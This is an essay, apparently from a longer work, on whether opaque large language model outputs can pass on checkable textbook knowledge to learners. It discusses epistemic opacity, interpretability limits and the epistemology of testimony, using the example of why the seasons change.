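# Whether Opaque AI Outputs Can Transmit Checkable Knowledge, and the Limits of Interpretability

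## The objection, the reply and the terms they use

A large language model (here simply a model) is a neural network that is trained on text and produces its answers piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Since ChatGPT's release in 2022, teachers and university staff have argued over whether anyone should learn from models, and part of that argument is about the nature of knowledge. Nobody who relies on a model's answer can follow the process that produced it. Some educators conclude that models are unfit to teach even the most settled parts of a subject. Others reply that a person can check a claim without knowing how the model arrived at it.

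A twelve-year-old asks a chatbot why the seasons change. It correctly answers that Earth's axis is tilted about 23.4 degrees from the perpendicular to its orbit, so the northern hemisphere tips towards the Sun in June and away from it in December. In June the midday Sun is therefore higher there, the days are longer and the ground warms up. One teacher objects that a true sentence is not yet knowledge when it comes from a machine whose workings no one in the school can follow. A second teacher replies that the machine's workings are irrelevant because anyone can examine the evidence for the tilt.

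The second teacher can produce that evidence. Earth is nearest the Sun in early January, during the northern winter, and Australia has its summer while Europe has its winter. Both facts count against many pupils' belief that summer comes when Earth is nearest the Sun. At 45 degrees north, the noon Sun is about 68 degrees above the horizon at the June solstice and about 22 degrees at the December solstice. Level ground there therefore receives roughly two and a half times as much light at midday in June as in December, leaving aside what the air absorbs. The change in Earth's distance from the Sun alters the sunlight by only about 7 per cent, and makes it weaker during the northern summer. A pupil can measure the Sun's height with a stick and its shadow.

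### How a model produces an answer

*Generative AI as cultural transmission technology* (Oudeyer, 2025), written for readers in education, describes a model as billions of small modules that each perform a fairly simple calculation. Adjustable numbers called parameters, which are random at the start, determine what each module computes. Training changes them in two phases. In the first, developers take billions of texts, hide parts of them and have the network predict the missing parts. An algorithm reinforces the parameters when the prediction is right and alters them very slightly when it is wrong.

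In the models behind chatbots, the gap is normally at the end of the text. The network receives an opening and predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word, by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the opening is "seasons change because Earth's axis is", the next token is "tilted", and the network gives that token a probability *p* of 0.25. The algorithm calculates the error as −log *p*, about 1.39, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. At a probability of 0.5, the error would be 0.69. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

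In the second phase, people score the model's responses to tasks such as summarising a text, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring responses more likely. Oudeyer was describing the models of 2024. Developers have since added extensive training on mathematical and programming problems, where a program marks the result right or wrong, and many models now write out intermediate steps before the answer.

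When the pupil types the question, the network turns it into numbers, passes them through its modules and arrives at probabilities for the first token of the answer. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next. The probability of a whole answer *x*₁ … *x*ₙ to a question *q* is therefore a product:

P(*x*₁ … *x*ₙ | *q*) = P(*x*₁ | *q*) × P(*x*₂ | *q*, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *q*, *x*₁ … *x*ₙ₋₁)

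Because of the draw, two pupils who ask the same question may get differently worded answers.

Engineers wrote the training algorithm, which set the parameters, but no engineer wrote a rule about the seasons. The process behind an answer is the chain of causes inside the model that led to it, and it runs through billions of numbers that no person chose. This makes the answer an opaque output, meaning that the person relying on it cannot follow how it came about. Even specialists lack explanations. New abilities appear quite suddenly once networks and their training texts grow large enough, and Oudeyer says the reason is still largely a mystery.

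The same training accounts for many of the errors. The texts contain mistakes, prejudice and propaganda, and training rewards the probable continuation, or the one human scorers like, whether or not it is true. The systems still answer questions unlike anything in those texts, often in the same confident tone. Oudeyer concludes that they have no intrinsic notion of true or false. That is too sweeping for mathematics and programming, where developers now reward correct results directly, but it fairly describes gap-filling. Still, the probable answer about the tilt of Earth's axis is also the true one, because textbooks and encyclopedias agree about it.

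### The objection in three premises

The first teacher's complaint becomes an argument once its assumptions stand on separate lines.

1. Nobody can trace the reasoning behind a model's output.
2. A source can pass on a claim as knowledge only if someone can trace the reasoning behind it.
3. To teach stabilised knowledge (roughly, what stands undisputed in the textbooks) is to pass it on as knowledge.

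Therefore, opaque outputs are unfit for teaching stabilised knowledge.

Premise 3 distinguishes teaching from delivering true sentences. If an app picks its explanations at random from a list and happens to show the pupil the one about the tilt, the pupil comes to believe something true by luck, and most philosophers would not call that knowledge. Transmission, the passing of knowledge from a source to a learner, requires something more, and premise 2 is a proposal about what that is. A teacher who can explain why the axis must lean has ruled out luck, but in the objector's view a source whose reasoning nobody can trace has not.

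The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, are trying to make premise 1 less true. Premise 3 is hard to dispute, though a demanding teacher would add that pupils should understand the tilt as well as know about it. Most of the dispute is about premise 2, the claim that knowledge cannot pass from a source without traceable reasoning.

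### Process and grounds

"The reasoning behind it" can mean the process inside the person or machine that made the claim, or it can mean the grounds, which are the evidence, proof or sources that make the claim worth believing, whoever states it. The process behind the chatbot's answer is an enormous number of multiplications in a data centre. The grounds for the tilt, which don't depend on the chatbot, are the changing height of the Sun, the length of the days, the opposite seasons of the two hemispheres and centuries of astronomical measurement.

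If the objector means the process, premise 1 is true or close to it, but premise 2 is far too strong. Nobody can trace the events in a geography teacher's brain that produce a sentence about Earth's axis, and the teacher has probably forgotten where the sentence came from. If transmission required a traceable process, schools could not transmit knowledge. If the objector means the grounds, premise 2 becomes plausible, since someone should be able to say why the claim is true, but premise 1 becomes false, because any astronomy textbook gives the grounds. The conclusion follows only if both premises are true in the same sense, and neither sense makes both true.

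The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach made a similar distinction in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) between the context of discovery, in which a thinker comes upon an idea, and the context of justification, in which the idea is tested against evidence. A common example is August Kekulé, who proposed the ring structure of benzene in 1865 and told an audience in 1890 that the idea had come to him in a reverie about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring structure because of how benzene behaves, regardless of how Kekulé thought of it.

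The objector can still reply that a claim anyone can check may be one that nobody has checked. An independent check tests a claim without relying on the model that made it. A pupil who carries one out knows about the tilt because of the check, and the chatbot has contributed a suggestion worth testing. Without a check, the pupil has only the chatbot's output, and evidence in a library the pupil never visits does not make the pupil's belief any less lucky. The process that produced the output then matters, because it determines how likely the output is to be true.

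A process can matter in this way without being traceable. People reasonably trust thermometers without knowing how they work, because others have checked thermometers against known temperatures. A record of correct answers could justify trusting a model in the same way, provided that someone independent kept the record and the new question resembles the old ones. The pupil can also ask the chatbot for reasons. The explanation may entirely misdescribe how the chatbot reached its answer, but a proof in it can be sound regardless of what produced it.

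### What counts as stabilised knowledge

Stabilised knowledge means claims that a field has stopped disputing and put in its textbooks, and whose grounds are open to the public. The definition draws on three writers who studied how research turns into lessons.

In *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935), the Polish microbiologist Ludwik Fleck distinguished textbook science from journal science. A journal article is provisional and personal. It reports what its author found under certain conditions, with certain reservations. Handbook compilers select from the articles, reconcile them and drop most of the reservations. Textbooks then introduce newcomers to the results, which are no longer tied to any particular author.

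Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, described the same passage as the settling of a dispute. *Science in Action* (1987) contrasts ready-made science with science in the making. While researchers still argue about a claim, they specify who made it, with what instrument and against which rival. Once the argument ends, they state the claim without qualification and build on it. Latour called such a claim a black box, because its users no longer look inside. People now use that phrase for AI models, which is awkward for the objector, because a pupil who learns about the tilt from a textbook also receives a black box, although astronomers know how to reopen that one. Arguments can also end for poor reasons, such as deference or fatigue, so the definition requires public grounds as well as agreement.

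In *La transposition didactique* (1985), Yves Chevallard, a French researcher in mathematics education, described how scholarly knowledge changes when it is taught in schools. Curriculum authorities select and rearrange it into knowledge to be taught, which teachers then adapt into what they actually teach. The material loses the problems that gave rise to it and the detours people took in solving them, and it is reordered to suit a timetable. A school chapter on the seasons therefore leaves out the process of discovery and often most of the grounds too, giving the 23.4-degree tilt of the Earth's axis without support. Pupils have always received much stabilised knowledge in this form, while the grounds remain within the discipline.

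The Pythagorean theorem fits the definition. Take a right-angled triangle with short sides *a* and *b* and long side *c*, and place four copies inside a square of side *a* + *b* so that their long sides enclose a smaller, slanted square of side *c*. The large square has area (*a* + *b*)², which equals the combined area of the four triangles and the slanted square, 2*ab* + *c*². Subtracting 2*ab* from both leaves *a*² + *b*² = *c*². No mathematician disputes the theorem, school textbooks contain it, and its grounds fit into a paragraph. A pupil who gets this proof from a model receives the grounds along with the claim.

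Stomach ulcers are a harder case. Until the 1980s doctors blamed acid, stress and diet, including in their textbooks. Then two Australian physicians, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, linked ulcers to a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. Most specialists rejected the idea, partly because they thought no bacterium could live in stomach acid. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium and developed an inflamed stomach. Trials in which antibiotics kept ulcers from coming back did more to persuade the field, and in 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Medical students now learn that the bacterium and common anti-inflammatory painkillers cause most ulcers.

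By the definition, the bacterial cause of ulcers was true but not stabilised in 1984, and became stabilised during the 1990s. Specialists had earlier stopped disputing the older view, textbooks contained it, and it had some public evidence, since drugs that reduce acid do heal ulcers. Whether a claim is stabilised therefore depends on the date, and a stabilised claim can turn out to be wrong. This problem also affects models, because medical writing from before the change is still available as training text. A pupil cannot check this claim with a stick in the playground, so an independent check means finding the trials or a reference work that reports them.

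A result published last month fails the definition, however good it is. Its grounds may be public, but other researchers have had little time to challenge it and no textbook includes it. A new theorem checked by a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, also fails the definition, although its grounds may be firmer than those for most of what textbooks contain. Whether researchers have stopped arguing is a separate question from how good the evidence is. A model trained before publication has nothing about the result in its parameters, so any answer it gives is a guess unless the chatbot's software looks the result up. A reader has more reason to worry about an opaque output here than in the case of the seasons, because there is no consensus to compare it against.

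### Who holds which view

The three premises are a reconstruction, and educators who oppose AI in teaching rarely argue in quite that form. The closest example is *There is no such thing as an ethical black box* (O'Sullivan, 2025), a short position paper for a conference at Dublin City University, which lists O'Sullivan's affiliation as Ireland's Higher Education Authority. It describes a "fundamental incompatibility" between most generative AI and the central principles of higher education. O'Sullivan argues that students and staff have to accept content without fully understanding how a system produced it, and that they cannot assess its validity if they do not know where the knowledge comes from. The paper does not separate these two complaints, although the first is about how the content was produced and the second is about the grounds for believing it.

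O'Sullivan uses "black box" mainly to mean a trade secret. Companies withhold their models' architecture, training data and parameters, and O'Sullivan expressly sets aside the technical sense in which a neural network resists explanation. O'Sullivan accordingly proposes open-source models, features that let users question the logic behind an AI's evaluations, and publicly funded systems, with the European OpenEuroLLM consortium as an example. Publication would address the secrecy, but it would not by itself let a pupil follow how a model's parameters produce a sentence about the seasons. O'Sullivan also objects to developers' use of copyrighted texts without permission and to the advantage that paid access gives to those who can afford it.

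In *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, an open letter to Dutch universities, Guest, van Rooij, Suarez Estrada and colleagues (2025) make a different argument that comes close to premise 2. They write that AI output is at best "accidentally true", and that it generally lacks citations and any connection with human reasoning and scholarship. The word "accidentally" repeats the worry about luck, which an independent check removes for each claim someone checks. The complaint about missing citations concerns grounds. It is somewhat weaker now that many chatbots search the web and attach links, though a link helps only a reader who opens it and finds the claim there.

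In *Bullshit universities*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025), two philosophers at Monash University, make a case against AI teachers in which traceability plays almost no part. Their title uses "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth, even if it happens to be true. They argue that telling someone something is an act for which the teller is responsible. Machines are not moral agents and bear no responsibility, so they cannot give testimony, the kind of telling from which people learn most of what they know. Sparrow and Flenady also deny that the outputs strictly mean anything. They borrow an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which a small child announces that the house is on fire and then starts playing with a teddy bear. The child does not understand the word "fire", because someone who means that sentence is committed to acting on it. A machine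 cannot act, so they conclude that it cannot mean what it says either.

Even so, Sparrow and Flenady concede much of what the reply needs. If a machine has only ever reported rain when it was raining, its report is evidence of rain, and they accept that a history of reliability can justify belief in AI outputs. But they think it too quick to conclude that nothing else matters for learning facts, because pupils absorb facts using skills, such as reading closely and constructing an argument, which they learn largely from people who already have them. They answer the comparison with books by saying that an author stands behind the words, whereas the designers of an AI may never see what it produces. In effect, they replace premise 2 with a requirement that a person answer for the claim. Even a perfectly transparent model would fail this requirement, while a teacher who checks the chatbot's paragraph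 on the seasons before handing it out would seem to meet it.

In a manifesto of late 2025, members of Atécopol, a political-ecology workshop in Toulouse, declared a "conscientious objection" to generative AI in education and research, and called its deployment incompatible with the values of rationality and humanism. The mathematician Harris translates their reasons in *A French resistance is regrouping*. The first is the technology's consumption of energy and materials. The second is the social damage done by the mines, factories and click-work behind it. The third combines harmful uses, such as deepfakes and emotional dependence on virtual companions, with the power that the industry's leaders gain. Because opacity is not among these reasons, the manifesto belongs to a different dispute. About 3,400 people had signed it after six months, according to *IAg*, a University of Montpellier radio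 programme with three of the signatories.

A more transparent model would therefore do little to satisfy the French objectors. In *IA dans les universités*, Collobert (2026) brought together one of them, Guillaume Carbou, and Olivier Wong of the University of Rennes, who is helping to build a shared public AI for French universities. Eighty institutions have joined the federation behind it. Wong's criteria include transparency, local hosting and low consumption, which cover much of what O'Sullivan asks for. Carbou answered that a more ethical AI does not settle whether universities need to spread these tools at all.

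Margaret Bearman and Rola Ajjawi accept premise 1 but draw a very different lesson from it. Their 2023 article on learning to work with the black box holds that AI, like much else in a complex society, "can never be fully explainable or transparent". In *Rethinking artificial intelligence through a relational lens*, Bearman summarises the article and describes an "AI interaction" as a person's work, in a particular time and place, with a technology whose outputs nobody can trace. Bearman and Ajjawi want students to learn to judge such interactions case by case. Students need evaluative judgement, a sense of what good work looks like, and should treat their own trust and doubt as cues for when to seek evidence that confirms an output. Bearman and Ajjawi do not claim that AI transmits knowledge, but the evidence they want students to seek can serve as an independent check, and students can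 find it without seeing inside the model.

O'Sullivan considers a similar approach, called critical AI literacy, and finds it insufficient because students who only evaluate outputs take no part in producing knowledge. Sparrow and Flenady consider the approach circular. Students need a discipline's standards to check what an AI produces, but the more they use AI while learning, the less likely they are to acquire those standards.

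## What it means for a model's output to be opaque

Educators who call AI a black box can mean different things. O'Sullivan is referring to company secrecy, while Bearman and Ajjawi think AI can never be fully explained. Premise 1 of the objection, that nobody can trace the reasoning behind a model's output, covers both of these claims and several others, some of which are truer than others.

### Opaque to whom, and when

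Philosophers of science were writing about opacity years before ChatGPT, because scientists already relied on computer simulations whose calculations nobody could follow. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the parts that affect whether the result deserves belief. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

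Let *R* be the set of relevant elements and *K*(*X*, *t*) the set of elements that person *X* knows at time *t*. The process is opaque to *X* at *t* if at least one member of *R* is not in *K*(*X*, *t*). It is essentially opaque to *X* if *X*'s nature makes it impossible for *K*(*X*, *t*) to contain all of *R* at any time *t*.

Whether a process is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it and when. A page of long division is transparent to a pupil who has learned the method and opaque to a younger sister who has not, though she may be able to follow it in two years. Which elements of a process are relevant can also vary between people, since one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds trivial. Discoveries can also change what is opaque. Humphreys argues that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require a simulation, the opacity between the equations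 and their application would disappear.

Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that some writers on AI treat opacity as a property of the system and others as a fact about a person's situation. Humphreys's definition concerns the person's situation, so it allows for what *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) calls perspectival opacity, which arises for only some of an algorithm's users. The definition is also very easy to satisfy, because one unknown element is enough to make a system opaque to someone. By this standard, a fridge is opaque to nearly everyone who owns one. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, therefore has good reason to treat opacity as a matter of degree.

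### Secrecy, lack of training and scale

In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell identified three reasons machine-learning systems are opaque: companies keep them secret, most people lack the training to read them, and they operate at a scale and in a way that even trained people can't understand. All three apply when a pupil asks a chatbot about the seasons.

A company could end this secrecy by publishing its model's parameters, or reduce it by showing users more than the finished text. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) classes a system as text-only if the user sees nothing but the response. Some programming interfaces also return the probability the network gave to each token, so a user could see whether a word such as "tilted" was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than the alternatives. The paper calls the limit on what users see a design choice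 and describes an industry trend towards showing less.

Teaching can at least partly reduce the opacity that comes from a person's lack of training. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, note that an interested person can learn the general principles of how these models work from videos and popular articles. Those principles do not explain why a model gave a particular response to a particular question, and specialists are not much better able to explain that than beginners.

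A model's scale can make its output opaque, as can the mismatch between its form of computation and human reasoning. Burrell contrasted mathematical optimisation over a vast number of dimensions with "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Creel quotes that contrast in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* and sets aside secrecy and lack of training to study the opacity that troubles skilled people who have full access to a system.

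### Every number on paper

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download. Suppose a school prints out the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. At a thousand numbers to a page, the printout fills 8 million pages, and a person reading one number a second without a break would need about 250 years to finish it. The network performs roughly one multiplication per parameter to produce a single token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need another 250 years to calculate the first token of the answer about the seasons.

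Humphreys partly blamed the speed of computers for opacity. Creel replies that speed is irrelevant, because even a trivial calculation runs too fast to watch, and anyone can examine its log afterwards. The obstacle is how much there is to read. But a reader with unlimited time would still face a difficulty, which a much smaller network illustrates.

A perceptron, a type of network from the 1950s, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ, and otherwise 0. With two inputs, each either 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when

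*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > θ

If both weights are 1 and θ is 1.5, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the perceptron computes "and". If θ is 0.5, it computes "or". Anyone can work out the rule from these three numbers, but nobody can read a rule for answering questions about astronomy off 8 million pages of numbers. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature.

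Creel's three levels of transparency describe the printout more exactly. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how its code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used. A person can have any one of these without the others.

At the functional level, engineers know the algorithm that trained a language model, but not the one that the network learned and now applies to the pupil's question. At the structural level, a programmer can read the code of an open-weight model and see which arrays of numbers it multiplies in which order. Creel grants that for smaller networks someone could trace every neuron's response to an image and so predict the classification. That person still would not know why the network succeeded or how much each neuron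 contributed.

Run transparency is the easiest kind to obtain for an open-weight model but among the hardest for a commercial chatbot. A researcher who runs the model locally can record the exact input, the random draw and all the activations (the numbers the network computes along the way). A pupil using a chatbot online usually cannot see the developer's instructions or tell whether the company has recently replaced the model.

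Humphreys later called this lack of functional knowledge representational opacity. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), he applied the term to deep neural networks partly because little is known about how they build their representations. In a 2017 paper, Rafael Alvarado and Humphreys had already argued that opaque representations have features that match no familiar concept in language, and asked whether some might be permanently unknowable.

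*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) goes further and describes language models as opaque both in practice and in principle. Whether this is right depends on what belongs in *R*. If every multiplication is a relevant element, a large model is essentially opaque to every human being, and so is a weather forecast. If the relevant elements are larger steps, such as retrieving a fact or combining two facts, a person might one day know them all, and how far interpretability research can get is an empirical question. Knowing a process rarely requires knowing its smallest parts, just as a cook can understand why bread rises without following each molecule of carbon dioxide.

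### Randomness, error and missing sources

A system can be opaque to its users without being random, making mistakes or failing to give sources, and it can have any of these faults without being opaque. People sometimes complain that chatbots are opaque when they mean one of these faults.

An output is opaque when people can't follow how it was produced, which is different from its being random. A pocket calculator always returns 391 for 17 × 23, though most people who use one have no idea how its circuits multiply. A coin toss is easy to understand, but nobody can predict the result. In a language model, the randomness comes from the software's draw for each token. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk from token to token, with settings that widen or narrow the draw. Cabitza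 and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, object that this description leaves out how the network produces the probabilities, which it does by transforming the entire preceding text through many layers. Those layers are the opaque part. A developer can remove the randomness by having the software always choose the most likely token, but the network will be just as hard to follow.

Some fully traceable methods are wrong. A pupil who adds fractions by adding the numerators and then the denominators gets ½ + ⅓ = ⅖, which is less than ½, and any classmate can see how the error happened. A model can also become more reliable while remaining just as opaque. In March 2023 Heersmink asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa* and got a nineteenth-century date. By July the answer was 1502, which is about right. Heersmink and co-authors could not explain the mistake and could only suggest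 that user feedback may have led to the correction.

Opacity makes errors harder to find. In Creel's example, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation in two standard cosmology packages, compared the results, and found coding errors. They did this without anyone first understanding all the code, but until then cosmologists had not known about the errors, even though many people used the software.

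An answer can link to five sources even if no one can follow the process that produced it. An anonymous encyclopedia entry may cite nothing, but if the site keeps a public revision history, a reader can follow every change that produced its wording. When Heersmink and colleagues asked two chatbots in August 2023 who was the first woman to win a Nobel prize, both correctly named Marie Curie, but Google's Bard linked to a Wikipedia list and ChatGPT gave no source. Bard's link helped a reader check the answer but didn't explain how its model worked. Both systems also invented references when asked for an essay on the philosophy of mind, including a book credited to the surnames of two real scholars, neither of whom had written it.

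### Whether people are any more transparent

Nobody can trace what happens in a geography teacher's brain either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) accepts that deep networks are hard to inspect and that transparency matters, but argues that critics of AI hold machines to a standard of transparency that no person could meet. A loan officer may favour a well-groomed applicant over an unshaven one and sincerely give a different reason for the decision. Yet in 2018 a UK House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy AI that substantially affects someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions.

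People's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to justify the choice. Most did not notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand more explanation from algorithms than from humans because they mistakenly believe they understand human decisions.

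Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of AI decisions should be at the same level as the ones people give one another. In their example, Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving to buy a home, and people accept that explanation without asking about her neurons. Their cases are decisions such as bail and loans, and they distinguish reasons for acting from reasons for believing. A lesson is about what to believe, but a teacher's thinking is no easier to trace than a loan officer's. The reasons for believing that Earth's axis is tilted, unlike Mary's savings plan, are not private to anyone's mind, so a teacher or a chatbot can give them.

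Critics of the double-standard argument mostly concede that people are opaque too, and look for some other difference between people and models. Four are relevant to a classroom: a pupil can question a teacher, the two share methods of inquiry, the teacher is accountable for errors, and the teaching profession vets its members.

In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers note that people cannot examine each other's neural circuits, so they ask for reasons, vary the assumptions and watch for contradictions. They recommend doing the same with AI. Pupils can question a chatbot, often for longer than a teacher would allow. But Chater and Myers warn that a model's justification may not reliably reflect the computation behind its answer, and that a system could pass every such test and still be unreliable. Questioning reduces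 opacity only as far as the replies describe how the answer was produced, and much of what people and machines say in reply instead gives reasons to believe the answer.

A stronger reply, which does concern opacity, is that pupil and teacher share methods. A pupil who cannot trace the teacher's thoughts still knows roughly what kind of process produced them, because the pupil also looks at the sky, reads books, remembers and misremembers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare human judgement with a model's text generation in seven stages and find a difference at each. The first is that people perceive a world, while models receive text or other encoded data. This comparison depends on knowing something about how models work. If the process were opaque in every respect, nobody could say that it differed from a teacher's.

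In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill bases a reply on a similar difference. Hill grants for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but argues that this settles nothing because human opacity is stable and much the same in everyone, while AI systems change quickly and vary with their data and goals. Hill is mainly concerned with catastrophic decisions and discrimination, but the point also applies to lessons. Teachers have long experience of the mistakes people make about the seasons but only a few years' experience of the mistakes chatbots make, and the next version may make different ones. Hill allows that the difference could vanish if there were one slowly changing kind of AI that people had observed for a long time. The difference is therefore one of familiarity, and a good record of a stable model could reduce it.

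A head teacher can hold a teacher accountable for a mistake without knowing how it arose in the teacher's brain. In the same way, a school could take responsibility for an opaque model's output.

Professional vetting is also mainly about accountability, though it provides evidence of reliability too. Universities examine future teachers and schools observe their lessons, both from the outside. Cabitza and Colombo object that Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider humans together with the institutions around them, but consider the model alone. They note that a telescope doesn't perceive as an astronomer does, but still contributes to knowledge within a practice that sets controls and assigns responsibility. Comparing a model to a telescope is fair only if such a practice exists for the model. When a pupil uses a chatbot alone at home, there may be nobody vetting it.

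The double-standard argument therefore succeeds against anyone who rejects models merely because their process is untraceable, but it does not show that schools should trust a chatbot as they trust a teacher. There is also good reason to demand more inspection of machines, because researchers can copy a network, alter it and run it again, which they cannot do with a teacher.

### Which versions of premise 1 are true

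Premise 1 is plainly true if it means that the pupil cannot now follow the process behind the chatbot's answer, and the same is true of the pupil's calculator and teacher. No person could work through every calculation a large model performs, since the calculations for one token alone would take 250 years.

A more demanding version is that nobody can state the whole procedure a large model has learned in terms a person could understand. That is true at present, and it would remain true but matter less if researchers could explain particular steps. The claim that nobody ever could state the whole procedure is a conjecture about future science. Humphreys's definition does not establish it, because the definition leaves open which elements are relevant.

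Two other versions of the claim that outputs are opaque are false. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model and record every number it computes, so it is wrong to say that nobody can see inside a model. It is also wrong to say that nobody can see the reasoning behind an output if "reasoning" means the grounds for what the output states. The grounds for a statement about the tilt of Earth's axis, for example, are in any astronomy textbook.

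## Whether a source that does not know can pass on knowledge

Premise 2 of the objection, that a source can pass on a claim as knowledge only if someone can trace the reasoning behind it, owes much of its appeal to an older idea. A stranger who has no idea when the train leaves can't let anyone else know when it leaves. Philosophers of testimony turned this into a principle about a listener *L*, a speaker *S* and a claim *p*:

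*L* knows that *p* through *S*'s say-so only if *S* knows that *p*.

Jennifer Lackey, an American philosopher who rejects the principle, compares it to a bucket brigade, in which nobody can pass on a full bucket without first having one.

If a source must know something to pass on knowledge of it, models may be unable to do so for a reason that has little to do with opacity. Most philosophers hold that knowing something involves believing it, and many doubt that a model believes anything. If models have no beliefs, a pupil who simply took a chatbot's word for the tilt of Earth's axis would have a true belief but no knowledge. Traceable reasoning would matter to the objector mainly as a sign that the source had reasons, and so might know. But a fully transparent model that believed nothing would still be unable to pass on knowledge.

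### The teacher who does not believe the lesson

Lackey's best-known counterexample, in *Learning from Words* (2008), concerns Stella, a primary school teacher and devout Christian who has believed in creationism since she was a small child. Her belief rests on faith, and she accepts that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it. She doesn't think she should impose her faith on her class, because she thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports. So she consults reliable library books, writes accurate notes and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her, without knowing her own view.

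Stella doesn't believe what she has told the class, so she doesn't know it. The pupils seem to know it, though, and if they do, the principle is false. Their belief is true and comes from a carefully prepared lesson. The lesson was not right by accident, because Stella would have taught something else if the evidence had pointed elsewhere.

Lackey concludes that people learn from what speakers say, not from what they believe. A reliable statement can give a listener knowledge whatever the speaker believes or intends, provided the listener has some positive reason to accept it and no good reason to doubt it. Another of her characters, Bertha, consistently misperceives wild animals and consistently lies about them, and the two faults cancel out. When Bertha sees a deer, she takes it for a horse and tells everyone it was a deer. Her reports are therefore reliable, even though her beliefs about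 the animals are wrong.

One can defend the principle by denying that the pupils know. Robert Audi, discussing a teacher of this kind, objected that pupils who take the teacher's word are relying on someone who would deceive them if keeping the job required it. This objection fits a teacher who follows orders better than it fits Stella, who follows the evidence. Still, it shows that the pupils' belief is only as good as whatever controls the teacher's statements, which matters for models too.

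A more popular reply grants that the pupils know and traces their knowledge to the biologists who studied the fossils, the authors who put the results in books, and the school that expected its staff to teach from them. Stella passed the results on without knowing them herself. Elizabeth Fricker has defended a principle that allows for this, which is that if a listener knows something through being told it, somebody knows it, or once knew it, in some other way. The biologists satisfy that condition even though Stella does not.

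Peter Graham devised a version of the case that blocks this reply as well. A creationist teacher who has mastered evolutionary theory finds a fossil and works out correctly that a certain species once lived in the area. The teacher tells the class but does not believe it. Nobody has known this fact before, so the pupils cannot have got the knowledge from an earlier source, yet they seem to be in much the same position as Stella's pupils. Anyone who accepts that comparison has to accept that telling can create knowledge as well as pass it on. Rejecting it preserves Fricker's principle but means treating two equally careful lessons differently.

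The outcome of that argument matters little for stabilised knowledge, such as the tilt of Earth's axis, because somebody already knows it. Graham's fossil case matters more when a model produces a correct statement that nobody has made before.

### Who stands behind a model

Stella relies on a library, a school and her own resolve to follow the evidence. A model relies on the people who wrote its training texts, many of whom knew what they were writing about, and on the developers who tested it. Robin Hill, a lecturer in computer science at the University of Wyoming, asked in Communications of the ACM whether the speaker behind a chatbot might be this whole collective of contributors, and whether their consensus could justify what it produces. Hill was inclined to think so, and compared the result to the kind of truth people expect of a dictionary or an encyclopedia. A chatbot's answer also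 indicates what a lot of people say on a topic, though Hill added that this is useful only as far as those people are coherent and diverse. If a thousand websites copied a mistake from one source, their agreement provides no more evidence than that source alone.

Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, likewise treats AI systems as the latest in a line of institutions through which people get knowledge. His keynote speech *Knowledge in an Age of Black Boxes* (2026) discusses them alongside Wikipedia and describes each one's risks, benefits and best methods of use. An institution can be useful without believing anything, though people have to maintain it.

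The comparison with Stella is closest where the texts agree. If astronomers had measured the tilt as 20 degrees, the textbooks would give that figure, and the chatbot almost certainly would too. Its answer depends on what astronomers found, through what people wrote, and Fricker's principle requires only that someone at the start of such a chain knew. An invented book title has no such chain behind it, since the network would have produced something equally plausible whatever books the library held. Some answers fall between these two cases because a model assembles them from several texts, none of which contains the conclusion. Some of these are sound inferences from things people knew, and others are true by accident.

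The sources are also selected differently. Stella picked her books because they were reliable, whereas training to predict text gives weight to whatever is common. Developers filter the texts and correct the results, but nobody goes through the sources for each sentence as Stella did.

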